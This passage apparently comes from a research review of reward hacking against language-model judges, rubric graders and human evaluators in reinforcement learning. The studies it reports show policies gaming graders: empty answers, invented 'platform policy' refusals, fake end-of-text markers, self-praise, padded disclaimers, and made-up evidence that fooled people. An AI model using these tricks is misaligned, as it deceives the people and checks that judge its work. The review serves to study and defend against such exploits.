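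Suppose the correct answer to a question is 18 and the policy answers 24. The judge can accept 24 only if it also arrives at 24, and so only if it gets the question wrong itself. For a judge that reaches its answer independently, this gives a limit:

$$F \le 1 - \text{the judge's own accuracy}$$

Of the questions that the policy answered wrongly, Qwen3-4B solved about 93% when it could reason, so its false-positive rate should be at most about 7%. The 1.2% rate is well below this limit because two wrong answers to the same question often differ. The 71.9% rate under the recompute prompt is far above the limit, so the judge was either copying from the policy's answer or not solving the problem at all. Zhou uses the excess over the limit, 0.649, to calculate the minimum information that passed from the policy's answer to the judge's, $2 \times 0.649^2 = 0.84$ nats, or about 1.2 bits. That calculation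 is valid only if the judge followed the instruction to solve the problem and then compare.

The original judge had little room to reason before scoring, because it had to put its score in the first field of a structured reply of at most 256 tokens, with any explanation after it. The improvement may come partly from the extra room for reasoning, as well as from the new judge's independence.

Training with a version of the reward in which the judge never receives the policy's answer prevented the hacking. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers in three Qwen runs, and about 0.5% of wrong answers in three Gemma runs with Qwen3-4B as the judge. Accuracy did not improve in either set of runs. The judge could solve 93% of the problems, while the policies solved between a fifth and a third, so Zhou had in effect trained the policies against a fairly good answer key written by a stronger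 solver. A policy would score highest under this reward by reproducing the judge's answers, including its mistakes. Two short rounds of training were not enough to show whether a policy would learn to do that.

The remedy depends on the judge being able to solve the task. Zhou had judges of different sizes sketch their own solutions to the programming problems before judging the same programs. The table shows the gap between score and truth when each judge chose among 16 programs.

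| Judge | Judges the program directly | Sketches its own solution first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | – | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-14B | – | 0.23 |

The smallest judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, did slightly worse than before. The larger ones improved but still had a sizeable gap. Two correct programs can look different, so the judge cannot use exact match to accept answers, and the limit on false positives no longer holds. The same problem arises with essays and medical advice. Zhou suggests that a judge could commit to a rubric or a set of tests instead, but did not try this.

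### How much the suppressed reasoning matters

Few developers would train a model with its reasoning switched off on problems it could solve by reasoning. When Zhou let the Qwen policies reason, they solved 76% to 88% of the maths problems, and the gap shrank to 0.09 to 0.13. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the policy was right 89% of the time and the gap was slightly negative.

The gap can be small even when the judge is unreliable. In the one maths run with reasoning for which Zhou reports the figure, the judge accepted 54% of wrong answers after training, but the model gave few wrong answers. The same judge could cause much more trouble on problems that the model gets wrong more often. How hard people find a problem is a poor guide to which problems those are, since Qwen3-4B solved 64% of the hardest MATH problems and had a gap of only 0.09 before training.

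The programming results suggest that suppressed reasoning is not the only cause. In that experiment the policy reasoned freely, solved about 30% of the problems, and had a gap of 0.28 in the initial audit. But Zhou only selected among the policy's programs, rather than training on them. The evidence therefore does not cover the most realistic case, in which a policy reasons normally and is trained against a judge on problems it mostly fails. The policies were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters.

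Training without reference answers can also go well. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B using a judge's estimated probability that an answer is correct as the reward. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 4.65 points, and the score-truth gap stayed stable during training. A comparison with random rewards, an important check for Qwen models on this benchmark, makes it unlikely that reinforcement learning alone caused the gain. The policy also improved on 1,758 training problems that the starting model mostly failed, but less than a policy trained with the answer key. Zhou's ceiling leaves the most room for hacking on these problems, so a stable gap on them would be more informative.

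### An accidental case with the answer in the prompt

Giving the judge a reference answer should remove much of this problem, because the judge then only has to compare two answers, but policies have still learned in training to exploit judges that were given the correct answer. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found that good references raised the average accuracy of 11 judges from 72.3% to 79.1%, with the largest gains for the weaker judges.

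Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, found an example by accident while studying how to teach models when to decline a question. The project's 16 GRPO runs combined four models with four reward mixtures. One reward came from GPT-4o, which compared the policy's answers to questions from HotpotQA, a general-knowledge dataset, with the reference answers. In the run that trained Qwen3-4B on this reward alone, judged accuracy jumped after about 400 steps. It also jumped on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions used only for testing.

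At the end of training, GPT-4o judged 31.3% of responses correct on a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. Before training, the figures were 5.3% and 8.0%. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o judged 50.7% of responses correct, while 16.0% contained the reference answer. A text match can miss a correct paraphrase, but paraphrases seem unlikely to account for differences this large. The training curves peak even higher, at about 95% of SimpleQA responses judged correct, and Su does not explain why the final sample is so much lower.

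When Su had GPT-4o grade the same SimpleQA responses five more times, it accepted 32% to 34% of them each time, so random variation in the judge was not responsible for the result. The responses had become longer and more heavily formatted, and many included a section of invented background information.

To test whether formatting was the cause, Su asked GPT-4o to restructure several models' responses without changing their answers, then had them judged again. The untrained model's score on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%, and two other models in the sweep gained about as much. The hacked model gained ten points on SimpleQA, almost as much as the others, but lost four on HotpotQA. Su argues that the hacked model barely moved because its formatting already suited the judge. This fits the HotpotQA result and the results when a different model did the rewriting, but not the SimpleQA gain with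 GPT-4o. Su does not report how many of the rewritten responses contained the reference answer, so the rewriting may have corrected some of them. The test is good evidence that presentation affects this judge, but weaker evidence that it explains the whole gap.

Su later replaced the long grading prompt, which included worked examples, with a five-line prompt to judge only whether the two answers mean the same thing. No later run has shown the problem. But only one of the original 16 runs did, and only four of those 16 trained on the GPT-4o question-answering reward alone, so it is hard to know how much the new prompt helped.

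### Collapses onto empty responses

Some policies stop answering the questions. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, using Qwen2.5-72B as a judge with access to the reference answers. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence rose sharply, despite a small KL penalty. After training, 94% of the policy's responses to 5,000 new questions were the same short phrase, which introduced some reasoning but gave none. The judge marked about 90% of these empty responses correct.

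This judge was good by the usual measures. In Zhao and colleagues' own tests, it scored 94.3% on a benchmark for judges with reference answers and agreed closely with human graders. But such benchmarks contain real attempts at an answer, and a policy in training can produce text that looks nothing like a real attempt.

Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges on ten responses without content, such as single punctuation marks and stock opening phrases. On average across five datasets, Llama-3-70B accepted them 81% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 67%, GPT-4o 15% and o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, 6%. Larger judges were not always safer, as Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 13%, though it agreed less with people on ordinary responses.

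They tentatively suggest that a large judge solves the question itself and compares its own solution with the reference, ignoring the response. Consistent with this, removing the question from the prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate from 88% to zero on GSM8K and from 79% to 3% on MATH. The rate fell only from 62% to 50% on a set of open-ended reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question to tell whether two answers agree. Solving the problem first helped Zhou's judges because the rule then compared their answer with the policy's, but it could do harm here because a judge that compares its own answer with the reference will find a match whatever the policy wrote.

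In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) measured how often such collapses happen. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 500 MATH problems for 500 steps with GRPO. The judge, Qwen3-30B, received the reference answer and replied yes or no. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge wrongly accepted at least 200 of its 8,000 responses. Five of ten runs collapsed on MATH and three of ten on GSM8K.

Across both datasets, 88% of the wrongly accepted responses were empty. A smaller group imitated the hidden text that marks turns in a chat. Gupta and Joshi note that the MATH runs that collapsed mostly settled on empty responses within about 170 steps. None of the ten runs collapsed after the researchers fine-tuned the judge to reject content-free responses, so GRPO does not produce the failure by itself.

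A policy with half a billion parameters rarely earns reward on MATH by answering correctly, which probably makes it more likely to learn an exploit. Three runs with a 7-billion-parameter policy had 96, 164 and 191 wrong acceptances. All are below the threshold for a collapse, though the two higher counts are close to it.

The choice of judge affected training in a way that testing beforehand would not have predicted. Li, Wu and Liu had also tested judges on a large collection of misleading strings, and general-verifier, a specialised model, resisted them best, accepting under 4% of them on every dataset. Yet all five training runs that used it as the judge collapsed. When a solution broke off before reaching an answer, the judge generated one and approved it. The earlier test had used strings found by searching other models, and these included no unfinished solutions.

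### People as graders

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that human evaluators can also accept more wrong answers after a model is trained. The study used PPO to train one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Both models were scored automatically during training. A reward model, trained either on general preferences or on human judgements of similar answers, scored the answers to questions. The score for programs depended on passing the two easiest unit tests, which roughly imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

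The researchers then hired 35 people to check answers, at three minutes per answer, and ten students to check programs, at ten minutes per program. They used hidden labels to identify the evaluators' mistakes. The table gives the results before and after training. The false-positive rates cover only tasks that the model got wrong both times.

| Task and training score | False-positive rate | All evaluation errors |
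|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

People approved between 6 and 14 percentage points more of the outputs after training, while correctness hardly improved. In the second setting, they did worse than chance at choosing between the two possible answers. They spent at least as much time on the trained models' outputs, so they had not become careless. The wrong answers came with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence, and the wrong programs were harder to read. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models improved and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

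Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code behind these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. They corrected the problems in one of the experiments, reran it and found no support for the original claims. Wen and colleagues' measurements still show that people with a few minutes per item missed many errors in these particular outputs, but the measurements are weak evidence that ordinary preference tuning leads models to produce such outputs.

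## Rubric graders checked by stronger judges

A message such as "My baby has a fever" has no reference answer. A good reply must be accurate, complete, relevant and safe, and two good replies may share hardly any sentences. Researchers therefore check a rubric judge against a stronger judge, or a panel of stronger judges, that they don't use in training.

### A weak judge, a strong judge and a panel

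Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each field, they trained one policy against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another against a strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, which costs much more to run. On the untrained model's responses, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1% of criteria in both fields, while the weak judge agreed on about 83% in medicine and 75.8% in science.

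The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. It used the same rubrics and grading instructions as the training judges, so any difference in scores comes from how the models apply the rubrics.

The training score from the weak judge rose until the end of the run or close to it. The panel's score for the medical policy went from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then stopped improving.

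### The exploitation rate

To find out how much of the new credit was false, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart on 300 test prompts per field. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge marks it as met now but did not at the previous checkpoint. The credit counts as incorrect if all three panel members reject it. The exploitation rate is

$$\frac{\text{weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

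Here is an invented rubric for advice on a sore throat:

| Criterion | Weight | Judge at previous checkpoint | Judge now | Panel members accepting now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the likely cause | 5 | Met | Met | 0 of 3 |
| Says when to see a doctor | 4 | Not met | Met | 3 of 3 |
| Explains why antibiotics rarely help | 3 | Not met | Met | 0 of 3 |
| Lists three warning signs | 2 | Not met | Met | 1 of 3 |
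| Gives a safe painkiller dose | 1 | Not met | Not met | 0 of 3 |

The new credits have a total weight of 4 + 3 + 2 = 9. Only the one for antibiotics counts as incorrect, so the exploitation rate is 3/9, or 33%. The judge also wrongly gives credit for the likely cause, but that credit is not new. The credit for warning signs doesn't count as incorrect because one panel member accepted it. If two rejections were enough, the rate would be 5/9, or 56%.

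The table shows how the rate changed during training.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 39% → 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | 63% → 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run under the weak judge, using policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The larger policies earned higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

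The rate can rise without the policy producing more false credits. If the policy runs out of criteria it can learn to meet, correct new credits become rarer and false ones make up a larger share. A separate test suggests that quality did fall under the weak judge. GPT-4.1 graded the medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, using rubrics written by physicians. The untrained model scored 0.214. The policy trained against the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. The paper reports that it lost 25% of its gain, but the paper's own figures give 19%. The policy trained against the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and kept nearly all of its gain. Each set-up was run only once, so chance could account for some of this.

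### What the judges got wrong

Across the four main runs, the panel unanimously rejected 53,447 of the training judges' credits. GPT-5.4 described each error in a sentence, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three types. The examples here are invented.

| Type of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | The rubric asks for a diagnosis and its cause, and the response gives only the diagnosis. |
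| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The rubric asks for a statement that the illness is not contagious, and the response says only that the patient can go to work. |
| Matching the topic instead of the exact claim | 29.4% | The rubric asks for a specific dose, and the response discusses doses in general. |

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type of error were nearly the same for both judges, in both fields and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these are general weaknesses of rubric grading rather than of one model. However, they told GPT-5.4 to describe the logical structure of each error without its content, which may have made different errors look alike.

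*MetaRubric* (2026) checks for undeserved credit by deleting the passage that supposedly earned it and grading the response again. Some responses keep the credit. Removing one such false credit can turn a response's GRPO advantage from positive to negative, so that training makes the response less likely instead of more likely. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a cruder exploit, in which the policy claims that its answer is correct or satisfies the rubric, and the judge can give such responses high scores.

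### When the rubric is at fault

To separate rubric errors from judge errors, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the medical policy trained against the strong judge with the untrained model on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not.

The panel also rated the responses from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric:

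| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The panel gave these verdicts without a rubric, but its prompt included instructions to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response. A prompt that put completeness first might have produced a smaller reversal.

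The rubrics, however, mostly rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. These criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Training raised the share of presence criteria that responses met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the others met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was for safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to almost any medical answer.

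Responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Among responses to the same prompt, those that met more presence criteria tended to contain more false claims, but the share of claims that were false was about the same. The policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims.

Mahmoud and colleagues stress that this evidence is only correlational. They also found a smaller drop in overall quality on HealthBench prompts, 0.24 points instead of 1.02, and link it to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. That explanation is doubtful, because the policy never trained on those rubrics and the judges rated responses without them. A more likely reason is that responses to HealthBench prompts lengthened less, by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8.

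*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested another explanation, that the fault lies in adding up the criteria. Suppose a rubric has four equally weighted criteria, one of which is to send the patient to hospital. A response that meets only the other three scores 0.75 under a weighted sum, but zero if all four must be met.

To see what a weighted sum rewards, the researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, no more than the effect of a harmless paraphrase.

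They then trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics. Its score on HealthBench's ordinary rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria held back from training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the two physician criteria, one of which was that the advice to seek care not be buried in text. The table shows how changes to the training reward affected the score on the physician criteria.

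| Training reward | Score on physician criteria |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, with more weight on critical criteria | 25.3 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, with one overall score from the judge | 36.7 |

How the criteria are combined matters, but changing it recovered less than 40% of the loss. A strong KL penalty recovered more, but only by keeping the policy close to where it started. Much of the damage may therefore come from what the criteria leave out, as Mahmoud and colleagues suggest.

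The reversal also depends on the task. On writing tasks, two judges without rubrics almost always preferred the trained model. On science questions, excluding ties, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of comparisons and GPT-5.6-luna in 90.3%, so preferences given without a rubric can depend heavily on the choice of judge.

### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* starts from the idea that a fixed rubric is easy to exploit. If every rubric rewards clear organisation, a policy earns that credit on every prompt by opening each answer with a tidy summary.

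The researchers trained Qwen3 models against GPT-4o-mini as the proxy grader and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, as the gold grader. For the 8-billion-parameter model with ordinary medical training, the gold score on difficult HealthBench prompts peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 points. After training on science rubrics, the gold score on research questions fell about 22 points from its peak.

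Their remedy changes only how the training program calculates the reward:

1. For each prompt, the program randomly drops a fixed fraction of the criteria, usually 30% or 50%, but always keeps at least three.
2. The policy writes 16 responses, and the judge marks each one against the full rubric.
3. The program scores all 16 using only the criteria it kept.
4. GRPO turns these scores into advantages and updates the policy.
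5. The program draws a new selection at every training step. Evaluation always uses the full rubric.

All 16 responses must share one selection of criteria, or mask, because GRPO compares them with each other. Suppose two responses both meet criteria 1 and 2 but miss 3 and 4. If the program scored the first on criteria 1 and 2 and the second on 3 and 4, they would get 1 and 0, and training would favour the first even though they are equally good. With a shared mask, their scores are always equal.

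On average, dropping criteria shrinks every response's lead over its group by the same proportion, and GRPO largely cancels that when it divides by the group's standard deviation, so the main effect is noise. Suppose one response is 4 points ahead because of a single criterion, and another is 1 point ahead on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 2 points, but the first has a standard deviation of 2 points and the second only 1. Training should therefore reinforce exploits of a single criterion less steadily than broad improvements. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism, and it gives little reason to expect protection against an exploit that satisfies many criteria at once.

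The table gives average gold scores over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy and field | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Most of these figures come from a single run. The researchers ran the 4B medical policy with 50% dropout twice, and the other run averaged 23.1, slightly below the result without dropout. The medical gains are therefore uncertain, but the science gains are larger and appear at all three model sizes.

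Dropout slows the decline but does not prevent it. The 8B science policy peaked at 67.5% and then lost 21.5 points without dropout, and peaked at 69.8% and then lost 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Stopping at the peak would work better for anyone able to do occasional gold grading. Dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower medical score than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered every aspect of quality.

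Many rubrics also state the same requirement more than once. If three criteria repeat it and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. The researchers therefore tried dropping similar criteria together. This raised late gold scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, but the largest gain is measured against the weaker of the two 4B medical runs.

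### Repairing the rubric

Another approach is to improve the rubric before training starts, which rubrics written by language models may need. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to write rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence could not answer. One question demanded an exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, although the evidence included no prevention trials. Its rubric gave full marks on one criterion for answering 0.0%. An attacking model gave that answer and scored 100 out of 100, while an honest reply that no estimate was possible scored 36. On 150 such questions, the attacker exploited 8% to 26% of the rubrics, depending on which model wrote them.

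*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of attack to repair rubrics. An attacking model writes a response that meets every criterion but contains a serious fault, and a separate quality judge confirms the fault. Another model then revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the faulty response loses marks and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. In one example, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the capital, so the repair adds a criterion for the false location. The process runs for up to seven rounds.

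The repaired rubrics picked the better of two responses 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for unrepaired rubrics. Having the attacker write a faulty response seems to help, since the figure was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults.

Yang and colleagues also trained three policies on 2,000 user prompts. Those trained with repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, and their advantage held after adjusting for length and style. The evidence that repair reduces reward hacking is indirect, because the researchers did not track a proxy score against a gold score during training. The quality judge's mistakes can also enter the rubric.

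An attacker working before training may miss exploits that the policy later finds. *EvoRS* (2026) instead repairs the reward during training. In one case, a model inspecting the policy's responses found many with word-count tags, placeholders or leftover template text. Several of these responses still scored highly, so the model added penalties for such text.

### What a panel can establish

Judges from different developers can make the same mistakes, as Zhou's maths experiments showed, so Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per field. They used macro-F1, which scores "met" and "not met" verdicts separately and averages the two results. A perfect score is 100. The three panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and their unanimous rejections scored 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science. They say these scores are in the range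 of agreement between human graders.

These figures support the panel's verdict on the weak judge, which scored 76.3 and 74.5, much more than its verdict on the strong judge, which scored 80.2 and 80.1, about as well as the panel. There is little reason in the human data to side with the panel when it disagrees with the strong judge, so some of the 15–28% of new credits that the panel rejected may have been correct. Mahmoud and colleagues call their exploitation rates lower bounds, but this holds only if the panel's unanimous rejections are right.

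The experts also graded responses from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, so their agreement with the panel is weak evidence that the panel can recognise exploits that appear only after training against a judge.

*Rubric Dropout* relies on how scores change over time instead of the size of the gap between the proxy and gold scores, because a constant error in the gold grader cannot make its score fall while the proxy score rises, although an error that grows as the policy changes could. For example, if the gold grader unfairly penalises long answers, its scores would fall as answers got longer, even if their content was just as good. The researchers acknowledge this limit and also look at the responses themselves. Late in ordinary science training, every response reached the length limit, and many consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. Visible faults like these make a fall in the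 gold score more convincing. A rising gold score is weaker evidence of quality, since a policy can also learn to exploit the gold grader's errors.

The choice of checker can also greatly change the measured exploitation rate. Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, the attacker's answers and their scores fixed, and changed only the model set-up that decided whether an answer was dishonest. The three set-ups gave exploitation rates of 33.3%, 75.6% and 66.7%. The two stricter set-ups flagged all 15 answers that the most lenient one had flagged, but Qin and colleagues do not treat this agreement as independent confirmation because all three used the same written description of what an honest answer could claim. The members of Mahmoud's panel likewise shared a rubric and grading instructions, so a flaw in either could mislead all three members.

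## Reward models and language-model judges compared

Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same model against a weak judge and a strong one, so they could attribute the difference in exploitation to the grader. Liu and colleagues used this approach to test whether a judge that reasons before scoring grades better than one that scores immediately.

The non-reasoning judges closely resemble reward models, which also give a score without writing anything first, but these judges were trained on scores instead of comparisons. The experiment is therefore a fairly direct test of what written reasoning adds.

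### Judges with and without reasoning

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 examples to directly predict the marks of their gold grader, gpt-oss-120b. The reasoning judges, which had up to 8 billion parameters, were first trained by distillation to imitate the gold grader's written reasoning and marks. Reinforcement learning then mainly reduced malformed outputs from 5–10% to less than 1%.

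Each judge then trained three policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, on about 117,000 prompts, with another 1,000 kept for testing.

Most policies trained against non-reasoning judges eventually got the top score of 9 from their judge. Their gold scores rose and then fell, as in Gao's experiments with reward models. With larger judges, gold scores peaked higher and fell later, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the fall, and neither did a KL penalty.

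With the reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the training score again approached 9, but the gold score kept rising too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. With the smallest reasoning judge, the gold score still declined late in training, though less severely than with a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

### Top marks for refusing to answer

The sudden rise came from an exploit. One test prompt asked for at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful. The Llama model trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge answered with a refusal based on a supposed "platform policy" against writing text. It then added a line marking the end of the response, a note praising the refusal, and an invented policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for.

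The gold grader gave this response a 9. In its written reasoning, the grader treated the invented policy as real and concluded that there was "no adversarial content". Liu and colleagues read 100 of the trained model's responses and found the same strategy throughout. The gold grader's instructions already included rules against such tricks, because similar tricks had appeared in preliminary runs. Rewriting the instructions to target this exploit did not help.

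The exploit also worked on a different grader, GPT-4.1, which compares a model's responses with those of a baseline model in the widely used benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4% and ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. How well the exploit worked depended on the task and the starting model. The Llama policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, and the two Qwen policies did not match its results.

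To see why the rising gold curve was misleading, write the two scores as

$$\text{gold score} = Q + E \qquad\qquad \text{judge's score} = Q + E + D$$

where $Q$ is true quality, $E$ is the gold grader's error and $D$ is the judge's departure from the gold grader. The gold curve reveals exploitation of $D$, which raises only the judge's score, but not of $E$, which raises both. For the refused essay, $Q$ is close to zero and nearly all of the 9 is $E$.

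Training a judge to imitate the gold grader more closely reduces $D$ but does not change $E$. A close imitation can therefore steer the policy towards errors that the gold grader misses. The slow rise in the first several hundred steps may have been real improvement, but the gold score alone can't confirm that.

### Similar agreement, different outcomes

Liu and colleagues varied how they trained the judges to find out what the rising gold score depended on. The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold grader on a fixed test set, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. A value of 100 means perfect agreement.

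| Judge | Agreement | Policies' gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rise, then fall |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 89.7 | Hacking, as without rubrics |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | High to the end |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled, low effort | 79.9 | More severe hacking than at medium effort |
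| 8B, reasoning, distilled, medium effort | 86.0 | Better than low effort, below high effort |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled, high effort | 89.3 | High to the end |

Distillation explained the difference in results between the two 4-billion-parameter judges, although their agreement differed by less than a point. Judges that learned to reason only through reinforcement learning led to the same hacking as judges without reasoning. Using Qwen3 as a reasoning judge without fine-tuning improved the policies very little.

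The gold grader wrote a rubric for each prompt. These rubrics raised an untuned 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the gold grader from 41.7 to 60.9, but they added only two points after fine-tuning and did not stop the hacking. The judge with rubrics agreed with the gold grader slightly more often than the best reasoning judge did, yet the policies trained against it received low gold scores.

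Reasoning effort is how much the gold grader wrote in the examples the judge imitated. The judges wrote about 43 tokens per response at low effort, 200 at medium and 980 at high. Longer reasoning was associated with higher gold scores, though the low-effort judge also had about a quarter fewer training examples.

These results rule out a simple accuracy threshold, at least within this range, because three judges with agreement of about 86 produced three different outcomes. Like the benchmarks that Zhao's judge did well on, the test set contained only ordinary responses and nothing like an invented policy. Gupta and Joshi cite a supporting theoretical result: the accuracy a trained model can reach depends on how the grader behaves when it is strict enough to accept almost no wrong answers, and small-scale measurements can't predict that.

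Distillation may have mattered because the distilled judges copied the gold grader's blind spots along with its reasoning, so whatever fooled them also fooled the gold grader. Or the distilled judges may have lacked the other judges' cruder faults, so the policy had to search longer for an exploit that worked on strong models in general. The policy's success against GPT-4.1, which no judge had imitated, favours the second explanation, but both could be true.

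### Comparing responses in pairs

A judge can also compare two responses instead of scoring each one separately. Liu and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter judges to do this, and rewarded each response by the share of the other seven in its group that it beat, so a response that beat five got 5/7. Each group of eight has 28 pairs to compare, and training took roughly six times as long as with separate scores.

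The reasoning judge picked the response the gold grader preferred 94.8% of the time, and the non-reasoning judge did so 90% of the time. As with single scores, training against the non-reasoning judge led to severe reward hacking, while training against the reasoning judge produced high gold scores. On Arena-Hard-V2, the policy trained with the reasoning judge scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, nearly matching o3 on both.

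The policy exploited the comparison format by restating the user's request with extra requirements that its own response happened to meet. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's real requirements and penalised the other response for missing them. The policy also wrote false end-of-text markers and praised its own answer repeatedly.

Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, had more success with pairwise comparisons. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden behaviours that they had planted in those models' instructions. They first tried two rewards that scored each investigation separately. One rated how concerning the findings were, and the other was pass or fail. Haiku learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. Rewards based on comparing two investigations of the same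 model were more robust.

In Rosu and Wang's best set-up, half of the training aimed to keep false alarms low. The trained model scored 72.7 for the quality of its investigations, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and 99.6 out of 100 for avoiding false alarms. They found that the training had to include models with nothing to hide, so the pairwise format alone does not explain these results. Pairwise comparison may remove some ways of inflating a score, but Liu's results show that it also creates new ones.

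### Graders that have the answer key

Reasoning can be a weakness in a grader that only has to decide whether an answer matches a reference. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems with several such graders. A rule-based checker compares the answer with the reference using hand-written rules. A generative judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, while a discriminative judge gives the verdict directly.

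Rule-based checkers almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected about 14% of correct ones, often because the format was unfamiliar. Huang and colleagues therefore added a judge that reviewed only the answers the rules had rejected. This design can recover correct answers, but any wrong answer the judge accepts becomes a new false positive.

Training with the rules alone raised the policy's average over six maths benchmarks from 41.0% to 55.0%. Adding an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model as the judge raised the average to 57.3%. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned that model to check answers. On answers the rules had rejected, fine-tuning raised its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and the share of correct answers it recovered from 0.49 to 0.62.

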